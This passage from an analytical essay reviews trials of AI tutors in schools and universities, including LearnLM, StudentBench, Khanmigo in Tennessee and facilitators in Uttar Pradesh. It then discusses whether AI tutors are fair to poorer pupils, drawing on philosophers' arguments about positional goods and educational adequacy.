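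The tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 messages unchanged or with only one or two characters changed, often to remove an emoji. They found just five factual errors. When they stepped in, it was usually because LearnLM kept sending probing questions after a pupil had lost patience, or because its tone was wrong. One tutor described pupils who had the answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM was still prompting them to explain it.

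This doesn't show how well LearnLM would have taught without the human tutors. They changed nearly one in four of its messages, and a conversation contains several. If each conversation had five messages from LearnLM and the changes fell at random, only about 26% of conversations would have no edits (0.764⁵). Some pupils might have given up if a tutor hadn't stepped in during an irritating exchange.

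Supervision also limits the savings. Every session needed one of 17 qualified teachers on call, although most of them thought AI would let them help several pupils at once. Because pupils switched back and forth between the two kinds of tutor, the trial can't show how they would have done after a term with LearnLM alone.

A newer study, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), tested AI tutors without anyone checking the messages, but on adults. It recruited 2,383 people, mostly American students, to prepare for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. Each spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos, and then took a test without help.

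People with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, and on average came within 0.6 points of those with a human tutor. AI and human tutors' results were close enough to count as equivalent overall and in maths, but not in the verbal section. One small, freely available model, Gemma 4 31B, matched the human tutors for about 7 cents an hour, compared with $75 for a person.

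StudentBench shows that AI tutors can now teach some things well without a person correcting every message. It is much weaker evidence that they can teach a 12-year-old who dislikes maths, because the participants were adults in a paid study and the researchers excluded people who made little effort or kept switching to other browser tabs. In a school, pupils who behave this way are often the ones who most need a tutor. The study also had no group that spent the hour doing practice questions alone, so some of the gain may come from practice rather than the tutoring.

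### A university where grades fell

The worst result for AI tutors comes from the University of Maryland, which wanted evidence before giving a study assistant to all of its 40,000 students. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues followed 2,379 undergraduates in autumn 2025. They randomly chose half of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses. Where both groups taught the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in the classes with the assistant. Students in those classes also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.

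Liu and colleagues suggest that students may have asked the assistant for quick answers instead of doing the activities their instructors set. Nearly three-quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college, which would be a serious problem if the assistant caused it.

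But only about 15% of the students who had the assistant ever used it, and Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement*, argues that this makes the main result implausible. If the assistant affected only those students, each would have had to lose about 2.5 SD (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to drop from the middle of the class into the bottom 1%.

The assistant could also have affected students who never opened it, for instance if instructors changed how they taught. Or, with only 15 instructors in each group, one group may have had more tough graders by chance. Only two instructors finished the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer, so the trial is closer to a test of an ordinary chatbot than of a tutor.

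Instructors who planned their own uses of AI got better results. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 SD, measured mostly by supervised paper exams. This estimate is also very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59 SD.

Randomised trials like these are better evidence than a company's usage figures. Liu also studied Goblins, an AI maths tutor available to about 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who did less. But the pupils who solved more problems may have been keener to begin with, which could explain their higher scores.

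### What the AI was compared with

| Setting | Length | Comparison | Adult present | Effect of the AI tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, high school maths | Four sessions | Practice with a textbook | In class | Plain chatbot: scores 17% lower; guided tutor: none |
| Sierra Leone, secondary maths | 8 weeks | Ordinary lessons | Teacher leading | +0.26 SD |
| Nigeria, secondary English | 6 weeks | No after-school programme | Teacher guiding | +0.23 SD in English |
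| Ghana, maths in grades 3 to 9 | 8 months | Study hall without Rori | In a school study hall | +0.37 SD |
| England, GCSE science | 4 weeks | Pupils' own revision | Varied between classes | +0.33 SD |
| Britain, maths on Eedi | 7 weeks | Human tutor by chat | Tutor checking every message | +5.5 points on the next topic, possibly chance |
| United States, adults preparing for the GRE | 1 hour | Human tutor by video | None | About equal |
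| University of Maryland | One term | Same courses without AI | Instructor teaching as usual | −0.37 SD, disputed |

Pupils in Nigeria, Ghana and England used AI in addition to their lessons, and none of these trials removed a teacher from a school. The gains are therefore evidence for AI as a supplement to lessons, not a replacement.

The Sierra Leone trial comes closest to testing whether AI can replace teachers, because Gemini lessons replaced half the ordinary ones. But it compared teachers using Gemini with teachers working without it. The gain of 0.26 SD therefore doesn't show how pupils would do if left alone with Gemini, without the planning, discussion and supervision that were part of every lesson in the trial.

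In one well-known exception, students in a Harvard physics course learned more from an AI tutor at home than from a class in which they solved problems together. But staff scheduled the AI sessions and supervised them over Zoom, according to The Hechinger Report. Harvard students are also far better at studying on their own than most pupils in a struggling school.

### What newer models might change

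Most of these trials used outdated models. The Turkish pupils had GPT-4, and the pupils on Eedi had a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models are more accurate and cost much less for the same quality. They may also get better at detecting when a pupil is tired of being questioned. Failure to do this was the most common reason human tutors corrected LearnLM. Some problems need only better software around the model. For example, LearnLM couldn't greet a returning pupil because it had no record of earlier sessions.

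More powerful models won't necessarily teach much better, though. In StudentBench, the most expensive tutor ran on GPT-5.5 Pro and cost about $21 an hour, while Gemini 3.5 Flash produced a similar gain for a twentieth of the price. GPT-5.5 Pro also took 31 seconds to reply, and in maths, students who got faster replies tended to write more, practise more and learn more. If a small, cheap model already has enough knowledge to teach exam maths as well as a person does, extra knowledge may add little.

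How the tutor chooses problems may matter more. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a trial with 770 high school pupils learning to program in Python. According to The Hechinger Report, all of them had the same chatbot, but half worked through a fixed series of problems and the other half got easier or harder problems depending on how they were doing. The second group scored 0.15 SD higher on the final exam. That fits the evidence from India, where Mindspark, software that set work at the right level for each pupil, helped the weakest pupils most.

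Better models could make the problem in the Turkish trial worse. A chatbot that is nearly always right is more useful to pupils who want to learn, but pupils can also copy its answers more safely. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* also warns that larger gains for pupils who start behind "will not come for free from improving AI capabilities".

And a better model can't teach pupils who don't use it, which was the main difficulty with Khan Academy's AI tutor in Tennessee.

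## How much adult help do pupils need to learn from an AI tutor?

Most pupils seem to need an adult to make sure they use an AI tutor, but that adult may not have to teach the subject. Whether AI can replace adults depends largely on this need for supervision, because getting pupils to use a tutor more can matter more than improving the tutor.

Suppose a pupil who discussed every mistake with an AI tutor would gain 0.3 SD over a year, and every conversation is equally useful. A pupil who discussed only one mistake in six would gain 0.05 SD. If a better tutor raised the gain from discussing every mistake to 0.4 SD, this pupil would gain about 0.07 SD. If an adult instead got the pupil to discuss half of the mistakes with the original tutor, the pupil would gain 0.15 SD.

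### One click away in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low ran what they believe is the largest and longest trial of an AI tutor in public schools, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over the two school years to spring 2026. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use the AI tutor. Struggling pupils in those grades used Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in the daily remedial maths sessions they already had with an adult. Sessions in the other grades continued as before, and in 14 schools these included other practice software.

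Khanmigo gave pupils hints and questions instead of answers. For most of the trial, pupils had to open it by clicking a button beside the exercise.

Pupils in the chosen grades practised for about 30 minutes a week. The programme raised their maths scores by 0.06 SD per school year on average, and by 0.08 SD in the second year, when they practised more. The first year's gain was only 0.02 SD, which could easily be due to chance.

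Practice alone could explain these gains. Pupils gained about 0.007 SD for each hour on the platform. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo estimated gains of 0.005 SD per hour on average, and 0.009 SD in the classes that used it most efficiently. Barshay (2026) reported in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that the AI tutor added nothing to practice on Khan Academy. That is likely but not certain, because no group in the trial used Khan Academy without Khanmigo.

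The AI tutor probably contributed so little because pupils made little use of it. Records of 563 pupils in the second year show that 96% tried it at least once, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most of the messages showed little thought.

| What pupils sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
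|---|---|
| A short answer to one of its questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A maths question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The short answers are hard to interpret because a tutor that keeps asking questions encourages short answers. But few pupils asked the tutor to explain something they didn't understand. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen pupil who wants a good tutor, but most pupils don't use it that way.

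Sal Khan compared Khanmigo to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for pupils to ask for help. "Some will; most won't," he said (Miami Herald, *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*).

Khan is more positive about the trial as a whole. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he argues that the most important figure is 0.14 SD, the estimated gain for pupils who took part for the whole second year. The lower figures include pupils who had caught up and left the remedial sessions, about two in five by the end. He also points out that Khan Academy was mostly being compared with other software, which made it harder to show a gain.

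Both points are fair, but the 0.14 SD is less certain than Khan suggests. The researchers got it by dividing the second year's average gain of 0.084 SD by the share of the time that pupils were still in the sessions, about 0.6. Khan writes that they isolated the pupils who stayed, but they avoided doing so because the pupils who improved most were the most likely to leave, and the comparison would no longer have been random. Their calculation assumes that the programme did nothing for pupils once they had left. If those pupils kept some of the benefit, the gain for those who stayed was below 0.14 SD. Neither figure measures what Khanmigo added to Khan Academy.

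### Two to five minutes a week

In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person could get younger children to use an AI reading tutor more. Their two trials involved 355 pupils, over 80% of them economically disadvantaged, in two American school districts. Pupils were supposed to use the tutor in after-school programmes in one district (grades 1 to 5) and during the school day in the other (grades 1 to 3).

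The researchers randomly assigned some pupils to work in small groups with a helper and the rest to work on their own. The helpers encouraged pupils and fixed technical problems, but did not teach reading. In the first district, the helpers were after-school staff. In the second, they were middle school pupils who were doing well in English, so that trial tested help from older children rather than adults.

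Pupils were meant to have at least two half-hour sessions a week. Those working on their own averaged about two minutes a week in the after-school programmes and five minutes in school, and nearly half never logged on. Helpers raised the averages to about three minutes after school and ten in school, even though conversation took up about half of each session with a helper. Both averages were still below the minimum of 30 minutes a week that the tutor's maker says pupils need to benefit.

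Reading scores were no better with a helper, which is not surprising because the after-school helpers had added only about 22 minutes of use over the whole study, and the older pupils about 98 minutes. The trials also can't show whether the AI tutor works, since every pupil had access to it. Robinson said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

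In weeks when they used the tutor, children working on their own averaged 13 minutes after school and 26 minutes in school, so they don't seem to have given up after a minute or two. But they used it in only four or five weeks of a programme that lasted 14 to 31 weeks. Robinson suggests some may have found it dull, or teachers may have given them other work. Helpers did not increase the share of pupils who ever logged on.

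As with earlier optional tools, the pupils who used the tutor on their own tended to have higher scores to begin with. They were also less likely to receive special education.

### Facilitators in Uttar Pradesh

The strongest evidence that an adult can solve this problem comes from government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, India. It is only indirect evidence about AI, because the schools had Khan Academy without an AI tutor. In 2023–24, only 44% of the 27,309 registered pupils opened the software even once, although teachers had received training and technical support.

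Oreopoulos and colleagues then randomly chose 28 of 83 schools to have a facilitator for 31 weeks. The other 55 kept their access to Khan Academy. The researchers recruited the facilitators, who were part-time contractors, mainly through local newspapers. The facilitators scheduled two Khan Academy sessions a week for each class, showed pupils how to use the tablets, stopped them from playing games and followed up on power and internet failures. They also checked pupils' progress and rewarded regular practice with certificates, medals and earphones.

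Pupils' use rose from 7 to 47 minutes a week, and they finished 0.44 standard deviations ahead in maths. That gain would move a middle-ranked pupil to the 67th percentile, and it is larger than most intensive tutoring produces.

The real effect may be smaller than 0.44 SD, which leaves out six schools where the researchers suspected cheating on the first test. Four of these were meant to have facilitators but had dropped out of the programme, mostly because they lacked devices or a connection. With all six included, the gain was 0.33 SD. The lower figure is a better guide to what a government could expect, because some schools will always have such problems. More than 40% of registered pupils also missed the final test, though the share was similar in schools with and without facilitators. An independent agency wrote the tests, but one of the three researchers works for Khan Academy.

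### Supervising and teaching

The three experiments look contradictory until we compare what the adults did.

| Where | Who supported pupils | Weekly use without them | Weekly use with them | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | A specialist or teacher in a daily session | Not tested | 30 minutes | +0.06 to 0.08 SD |
| After-school programmes | Programme staff | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | No gain |
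| Two American schools | Older pupils | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | No gain |
| Uttar Pradesh | Facilitators | 7 minutes | 40 to 47 minutes | +0.33 to 0.44 SD |

The effects in the last column are not directly comparable, because the Tennessee trial measured the effect of switching to Khan Academy in sessions that already had an adult, while the others measured the effect of adding a person.

Use was high where somebody protected the time for it. Tennessee had a compulsory daily session, and the facilitators in Uttar Pradesh had a fixed timetable slot and the state government's backing. The American reading programmes also had planned sessions, but most pupils didn't use the software in most weeks. A friendly helper, especially a 13-year-old, can encourage the children in the room but probably can't stop a teacher from using the time for something else.

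A supervisor makes sure that the session happens and that pupils work, and removes whatever is stopping them, while a teacher decides what a pupil should learn next and notices and explains what the pupil has misunderstood. The adult's most visible contribution in Uttar Pradesh was supervision. This fits earlier evidence from Rajasthan, where pupils used Mindspark much less after the programme cut lab assistants who had never taught maths.

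Besides keeping order, the facilitators in Uttar Pradesh chose which exercises to assign and spent about six weeks on material that pupils should have learned in earlier grades. Those are partly teaching decisions, and they may have affected how much pupils learned. Pupils with a facilitator mastered about three skills per hour of practice, compared with two in the other schools, according to *Strengthening Implementation of Computer-assisted Learning (CAL) to Improve Student Math Outcomes*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes.

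The gain also seems too large to come from extra practice alone. Pupils with a facilitator did about 19 more hours of maths practice than the others. Their gain of 0.44 SD works out at 0.023 SD per extra hour, three times the gain per hour in Tennessee. Some of that difference may be because Khan Academy replaced weaker teaching or software than it did in Tennessee, and some may come from the facilitators' choice of exercises or the prizes.

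The adults in Tennessee were specialists and classroom teachers, who may well have explained maths to pupils who got stuck. So neither experiment shows that pupils would do as well with an adult who could only keep order and restart a tablet.

### A cheaper adult

These results are a good argument against leaving pupils alone with an AI tutor, but they also suggest that a school could employ a facilitator instead of a teacher if the adult's main job is to make sure that pupils practise. The programme in Uttar Pradesh cost only about $24 per pupil per year, of which 61% went on the facilitators' pay and training. Wages would be higher in a richer country, but a facilitator would still usually cost less than a qualified maths teacher.

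A school that made this change could truthfully say that every room had an adult in it, and could cite a randomised trial in support. The adults would resemble Rose Luckin's "bouncers and minders", though the evidence suggests that good minders can help pupils learn a great deal.

However, the trial in Uttar Pradesh doesn't show that facilitators and software can replace maths teachers entirely. Schools there normally had six maths lessons a week, and the facilitators ran two Khan Academy sessions, so teachers probably still taught most of the lessons. We don't know what would have happened if facilitators and software had taken over all six. About 40% of the extra practice also took place outside school hours, which is easier to arrange at a boarding school.

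When a pupil is stuck, a maths teacher can notice the wrong answer and explain it without waiting to be asked. A facilitator who doesn't know the maths can only tell the pupil to ask the AI tutor, watch a video or try again. But pupils in Tennessee rarely asked the AI tutor. Replacing the teacher with a facilitator would work much better if the AI tutor could get pupils to accept its help.

### Could better design do the adult's job?

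Developers reply that pupils ignored Khanmigo because they had to ask for help, and that a tutor that offered help unprompted would do better. On 29 January 2026, during the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made a small change so that Khanmigo opened automatically shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low detected no difference in how often pupils messaged it.

Giving the tutor a voice doesn't ensure that pupils use it either. Amira listens to children read, so they don't need to type questions. But in Utah, only 249 of 8,036 young pupils at risk of falling behind in reading (about 3%) used it for the recommended time, according to LA School Report.

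A more thorough redesign has had some success. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, built their own maths program and tested it on more than 6,000 pupils in the same Tennessee county. Its AI tutor led pupils through the solution after a mistake. The researchers randomly decided who had the AI tutor, and also who had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. Pupils used the program for one lesson and took a short test about a week later.

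Among pupils who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, those with the AI tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to answer correctly on their next attempt after a mistake. They also worked more slowly and reached fewer questions. A week later, 40.2% of them correctly answered a question like the ones they had practised first, compared with 37.0% of those without the AI. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 15 if the AI made no difference. The AI had no clear effect on later scores among pupils who could move on whenever they liked.

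So an AI tutor can get pupils to accept more help by giving them a reason to want it. But the study covered a single lesson, when the software was still new to pupils. Their teachers were also in the room, with instructions to help with technical problems but not with maths. The result is better evidence that an AI tutor can work when an adult supervises than that it can work without one.

Khan Academy has made similar changes on a larger scale. Its *Learning in the Open* reported that only about 15% of pupils with access to Khanmigo engaged with it. The report doesn't define "engage", so we can't compare that figure directly with the 96% who tried Khanmigo in Tennessee, but the difference suggests that regular sessions with an adult get many more pupils to try it.

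Khan Academy's *Built in the Open* describes the new version. About 5,100 pupils in five districts tried it in 2025–26, and the charity planned to give it to all its partner districts in summer 2026. Khanmigo now offers help during exercises, and can explain a solution more directly after a pupil gets the answer wrong. Pupils see a list of work to finish and earn rewards called Gems. Part of the redesign works by helping teachers supervise, through a dashboard that shows who has practised and who is stuck.

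The article quotes enthusiastic teachers and pupils but gives no test scores. Khan Academy has published some results from about 20 product tests between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that telling Khanmigo how a pupil had done on recent problems improved the pupil's chance of getting the next one right by 3.4%, and that offering a review of earlier skills improved it by 2.7%. These gains are useful, but they come from pupils who were already talking to Khanmigo. They don't show whether pupils who used to ignore it have started to use it, or how much anyone learns over a year.

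Even Khan's case for the redesign keeps an important role for the teacher. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan expects the AI to give immediate feedback so that the teacher has more time to motivate discouraged pupils and work with small groups. A school that had replaced the teacher with a facilitator would still have someone to encourage pupils, but it might not have anyone who could teach the small groups.

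## Is an AI tutor unfair to poorer pupils if the alternative is no tutor?

Pupils who would otherwise have had no tutor often learn something from an AI tutor, at least when their school organises the sessions. This suggests a simple defence of giving AI tutors to poorer pupils, even if richer pupils have human ones. It has three premises:

1. Poorer pupils learn more with the AI tutor than they would with no tutor.
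2. Nobody is worse off because poorer pupils have it.
3. A policy that helps some people and leaves nobody worse off wrongs nobody.

The defence compares an AI tutor with no tutor, so it doesn't apply to a school that cuts lessons to pay for the software. Even without cuts, the first premise isn't always true. Turkish pupils who practised with a plain chatbot did worse on their test. Many American children left alone with an AI reading tutor never logged on, though that is more a waste of money than an injustice. The premise is most likely to hold where teachers are scarce, because pupils there have the least to lose. The other two premises are harder to defend.

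### Who loses a university place

Education is partly a positional good, which Harry Brighouse (2004) defines in *More on Positional Goods* as a good whose absolute value to the people who have it depends on how much they have compared with others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Educational Opportunity* points out that some of education's value isn't positional. You can enjoy a novel just as much if everybody else can read, but your exam results are worth less to you if others applying for the same university place have better ones.

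Suppose 1,000 richer and 1,000 poorer pupils compete for 400 university places, which go to those with the highest exam scores. In each group, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (SD) of 10 marks. The richer pupils average 53 marks and the poorer pupils 47. Tutoring then raises every richer pupil's score by 3 marks (0.3 SD) and every poorer pupil's by 1 mark (0.1 SD).

| Gain for richer pupils | Gain for poorer pupils | Places for richer pupils | Places for poorer pupils |
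|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 281 | 119 |
| 3 marks | None | 316 | 84 |
| 3 marks | 1 mark | 305 | 95 |

When both groups gain, the score needed for a place rises from about 59 to about 61. A poorer pupil whose score rises from 59 to 60 no longer gets in, while a richer pupil whose score rises from 58 to 61 now does. In total, 24 poorer pupils lose a place, even though every poorer pupil has learned more.

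Whether AI tutors are to blame depends on what would have happened without them. If they produced both gains, perhaps because richer schools had more staff to make sure that pupils used them, then poorer pupils lost those 24 places because of AI tutors. But if the richer pupils already had human tutors, the right comparison is with the second row, and poorer pupils gain 11 places from the AI tutor. England is closer to this second case, because better-off families there were already more likely to hire tutors before ChatGPT existed, and the government's plan is for disadvantaged pupils. But if richer families buy AI tutors too, the poorer pupils' advantage shrinks.

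Even in the second case, 11 richer pupils are worse off because they lose their places. Few people would call that unjust, since these pupils would not have got in without the tutors their parents paid for. A defender could change the premise to say that nobody loses anything they had a fair claim to. But then we have to decide what is fair before we can use the argument, and "better than nothing" was appealing because it seemed to avoid that question.

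If poorer pupils lose university places because richer families hire private tutors, one remedy is to stop richer families from hiring them. Philosophers call this levelling down, because it takes something from people who are ahead without giving it to anyone else. In *Educational Equality versus Educational Adequacy*, Brighouse and Swift (2008) argue that this would sometimes be right. They think parents may read bedtime stories to their children, despite the advantage this gives, because it is part of a close family relationship. Paying a maths tutor for a child who is already ahead usually isn't part of that relationship, so they think fairness to other children should come first. They would let parents hire a tutor for a child whose education would otherwise be worse than other children's.

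The philosopher Debra Satz objects that many parents pay for lessons because they value learning, not to put their own children ahead of others, and that parents who both work have less time to teach their children themselves. Brighouse and Swift reply that parents who value learning for its own sake could help other people's children learn too.

Freiman argues in *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education* that a cap on educational spending could hurt poorer children, because some of what rich parents spend on their own children also benefits others. That is plausible when, say, parents raise money for a school that poorer children also attend, but much less so when they hire a private tutor to come to the house.

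Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, suggests we could instead help people who are behind by expanding the supply of what they are competing for, or by making their rank matter less. In the example, the university would have to add about 71 places, or 18%, for 119 poorer pupils to get in again. Even that might not fully compensate them, since a degree may be worth less to employers when more people have one.

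### Who decided there would be no tutor

People who call an AI tutor "better than nothing" also assume that having no tutor is the right comparison, but sometimes pupils have no tutor because somebody decided not to pay for one.

Suppose a government ends a tutoring programme that raised scores by 0.3 SD, and two years later gives the same schools an AI tutor that raises them by 0.1 SD. Pupils now score 0.1 SD higher than pupils did the year before, but 0.2 SD lower than they would have under the old programme. Both comparisons are accurate, but the minister would probably mention only the first. England's recent history, with the end of the National Tutoring Programme, is a little like this.

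Long-standing arrangements are choices too. American schools depend heavily on local property taxes, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Finland funds its schools nationally and gives more to those with many immigrant pupils or unemployed parents. If a poor American district can't afford tutors, that is partly because its state chose to rely so heavily on local property taxes. Brighouse and Swift warn against treating an inequality as beyond criticism just because it helps disadvantaged people relative to a "theoretically arbitrary, status-quo-dependent, baseline".

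A head teacher can fairly reply that none of this helps much with the day-to-day decisions they face. They did not set the school's budget and can't bring back a national programme. Refusing the AI tutor in protest would leave the pupils, who had no say in the budget either, without any tutor.

The reply that the alternative is no tutor is a good one, but it works better for some decision-makers than for others. It seems fair to compare the AI tutor with the best other use of the money a decision-maker controls. For a head with £5,000 to spend, that might be human tutoring for about 16 children at £300 each, the price Admirals Academy used to pay. This would do some good, but a head could reasonably prefer to help the whole school a little.

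England's government controls far more money. On the rough figures given earlier, it could provide human tutoring in groups of three for £203 million, so if the alternative to an AI tutor is no tutor, that is because the government has chosen not to fund one. Malawi's government has much less choice, because the money it plans to spend on tablets might pay for only a third of a teacher per class. Malawi's government or an English head can therefore defend an AI tutor as "better than nothing" more convincingly than an English minister can.

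### Enough for everyone, or equal chances?

If the choice of baseline matters, we need some idea of what poorer pupils are owed. Philosophers disagree about whether they are owed an education that is good enough or one as good as richer pupils get.

This dispute has had practical consequences in American lawsuits over school funding. In 1973 the US Supreme Court ruled that unequal funding caused by differences in property tax did not violate the constitution. Campaigners turned to state courts, where they have had more success asking for an *adequate* education than for an equal one.

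Anderson (2007), in *Fair Opportunity in Education*, defends adequacy with a high minimum. According to Brighouse and Swift, the minimum is an education that would enable a pupil to complete a serious four-year college degree. Above that, parents may buy as much extra as they like. Anderson also thinks that future leaders need an education that makes them responsive to the people whose lives they will affect. If a very good AI tutor helped every poorer pupil reach the minimum, Anderson's principle would allow richer pupils to have human tutors as well. But a gain of 0.1 SD would leave many struggling pupils far below the minimum. They would still have a claim to more help, even if the AI tutor was better than nothing.

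Satz (2008), in *Equality, Adequacy, and Educational Policy*, ties an adequate education to equal citizenship and argues that a school system cannot be adequate if it completely separates poor children from wealthy ones. On this view, there could be something wrong with teaching poorer children by software in one set of schools and richer children by people in another, even if both groups got the same marks. Many schools are already divided by income, though, so AI tutors would add to an existing separation.

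Satz and Anderson also think the adequate level depends on what other people know. To serve on a jury or have a decent chance at college, you need to know more if everyone else does. If human tutors raise the standard colleges expect, an AI tutor that was once enough for poorer pupils might no longer be. This brings adequacy closer to equality but makes the threshold harder to specify. *Inadequate for Democracy* argues that tying the threshold to democratic citizenship leads either to a precise and demanding standard with antidemocratic implications, or to a minimal one.

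Brighouse and Swift accept that adequacy matters but deny that it is enough. In their example, every child in a country already has an adequate education, and the school system receives a windfall. Adequacy doesn't determine who should get the money, so the government could spend it all on helping middle-class children get into elite universities. Brighouse and Swift think fairness is a reason to spend it on children whose prospects are below the median. If the windfall paid for human tutors, their principle would favour giving those tutors to the pupils who have only the AI.

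Their view is more favourable to AI tutors than we might expect from people who care so much about equality. They think improving the lives of those with the worst prospects matters more than equality, so they would not take a useful AI tutor away from poor children because richer children had something better. They would still call the arrangement unfair and ask why it had to be. Their answer for education in general is that some people are unwilling to give up resources for other people's children.

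Both sides would probably let poorer pupils have a good AI tutor, but they would disagree about when the government could stop there. Anderson could be satisfied once every pupil had reached a high enough standard, while Brighouse and Swift would still object to a large gap above it. Many pupils in poorer schools are well below Anderson's standard, so both views support giving them more than an AI tutor with a small effect.

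### What test scores miss

So far, 0.1 SD from software has counted the same as 0.1 SD from a person. But human tutors and teachers may do things that a maths test doesn't measure. Chalkbeat's *Intensive tutoring is great for academics* (2024) describes Ethen, a 12-year-old whose maths tutors joke with him and play chess when he finishes his work early.

The best evidence that such effects matter is about classroom teachers. *The Full Measure of a Teacher*, by the economist Kirabo Jackson in Education Next, reports a study of about 574,000 ninth graders in North Carolina between 2005 and 2012. Jackson combined their absences, suspensions, grades and progress to tenth grade into an index of behaviour. He then estimated how much each maths or English teacher improved pupils' behaviour and test scores beyond what their earlier records predicted. To avoid counting the same pupils twice, he judged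 each teacher by the results of pupils in other years.

Teachers who were good at improving behaviour or raising test scores were often not good at both. Among the third of teachers who improved behaviour most, only 58% were above average at raising test scores. Improving behaviour also had more effect on whether pupils finished school. Compared with an average teacher, a teacher at the 85th percentile for improving behaviour raised a pupil's chance of graduating on time by 1.46 percentage points, while one at the 85th percentile for raising test scores raised it by only 0.12 points.

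An increase of 1.46 points is small for one pupil, but it comes from one teacher in one year. Suppose a school replaced average ninth-grade teachers with software that raised test scores just as much but affected behaviour only as much as a teacher at the 15th percentile. About 15 fewer pupils out of 1,000 would graduate on time, and the school could not detect this from its test results.

We don't know whether software would be that bad, because Jackson compared teachers with each other. His index also includes grades, which a generous teacher can raise without changing how pupils behave. But the study is a good reason not to treat a teacher and an AI tutor as equivalent just because their pupils get similar marks.

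More direct evidence about tutors comes from Washington, D.C. In *The Impact of High-Impact Tutoring on Student Attendance*, Lee, Loeb and Robinson (2025) studied 4,222 pupils who had human tutoring in 2022–23, about three-quarters of them economically disadvantaged. They compared each pupil's attendance on days with and without a scheduled session, allowing for dates when absence was high for everybody. Comparing tutored pupils with untutored classmates could have been misleading, because schools had chosen pupils who were struggling.

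Pupils were absent on 17.2% of days without tutoring. On tutoring days, they were 1.2 percentage points less likely to be absent, a reduction of 7%. The design of the tutoring made a large difference.

| Tutoring | Change in absence on tutoring days |
|---|---|
| All programmes | −1.2 points |
| After school | −0.7 points |
| During the school day | −1.9 points |
| Three to four pupils per tutor | −0.7 points |
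| One or two pupils per tutor | −3.8 points |
| During the day, one or two pupils, at least three sessions a week | −5.5 points |

For a pupil with three sessions a week, the average effect is only 1.3 more days at school a year, which Lee admitted to The Hechinger Report "feels minimal". With all three features in the last row, the gain would be nearly six days. Absence fell more than average, by 2.6 points, among pupils who had missed more than 30% of the previous year. High school pupils as a whole showed no clear effect.

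The study may overstate the benefit. A pupil who was going to skip one day that week might skip Tuesday because tutoring was on Monday. Attendance on tutoring days would then look better, although the pupil missed just as much school. A randomised trial avoids this problem by comparing attendance over the whole year. Lee and colleagues report that Bhatt and colleagues' trial of Saga's high school tutoring found no significant effect on absence, even though pupils learned a lot more maths. In an Italian trial during the pandemic, however, online tutoring made middle school pupils 10 percentage points more likely to attend their online classes.

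It is also unclear why the Washington pupils came in. They may have liked their tutors, but Lee and colleagues could not confirm that pupils saw the same tutor each time. Some may have come because an adult was expecting them, or because they had begun to understand the work. An AI tutor might help pupils understand the work, but it is harder to see how it could make them feel that someone is expecting them, especially if they can use the same software at home.

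Most of the evidence on AI tutors doesn't show which of these benefits they provide, because the main results from Sierra Leone, England and Tennessee are test scores. NSSA lists pupils' emotional needs and long-term cognitive development among the open questions, and says AI does not yet replicate human relationships. We also don't know how much of the benefit a facilitator could provide by sitting with pupils while the software taught them, though the medals that facilitators gave out in Uttar Pradesh might well make a child feel noticed.

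Pupils who would have had no tutor are not necessarily worse off with an AI one. They had no tutor to joke or play chess with before, and they lose contact with adults only if the software takes up time they would have spent with a teacher. But richer pupils' human tutors may give them these things as well as higher marks. If so, the difference between 0.1 and 0.3 SD on a maths test understates how much more the richer pupils get.

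## Which designs and policies would keep human teaching in poorer schools?

AI can help human teachers and tutors instead of replacing them. The best-tested example is Tutor CoPilot, which advises human tutors while they teach. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested it with FEV Tutor, a company whose tutors taught maths by typed chat to pupils in a school district in the southern United States.

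When a pupil makes a mistake, the human tutor can click a button to get three suggested replies. The tutor can send one, edit it, or ask for a different approach, such as getting the pupil to explain an answer. The suggestions draw on how experienced teachers described their thinking when responding to pupils' mistakes. Pupils see only what the tutor sends.

About half of the 783 tutors, chosen at random, had the tool for seven weeks in spring 2024. Their 1,013 pupils were in grades 3 to 6 and working below grade level, and two-thirds were economically disadvantaged. Each lesson ended with a short quiz.

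| Tutors | Pupils passed the quiz, without the tool | Pupils passed the quiz, with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 66% |
| Lowest-rated third | 56% | 65% |
| Least experienced third | 61% | 68% |

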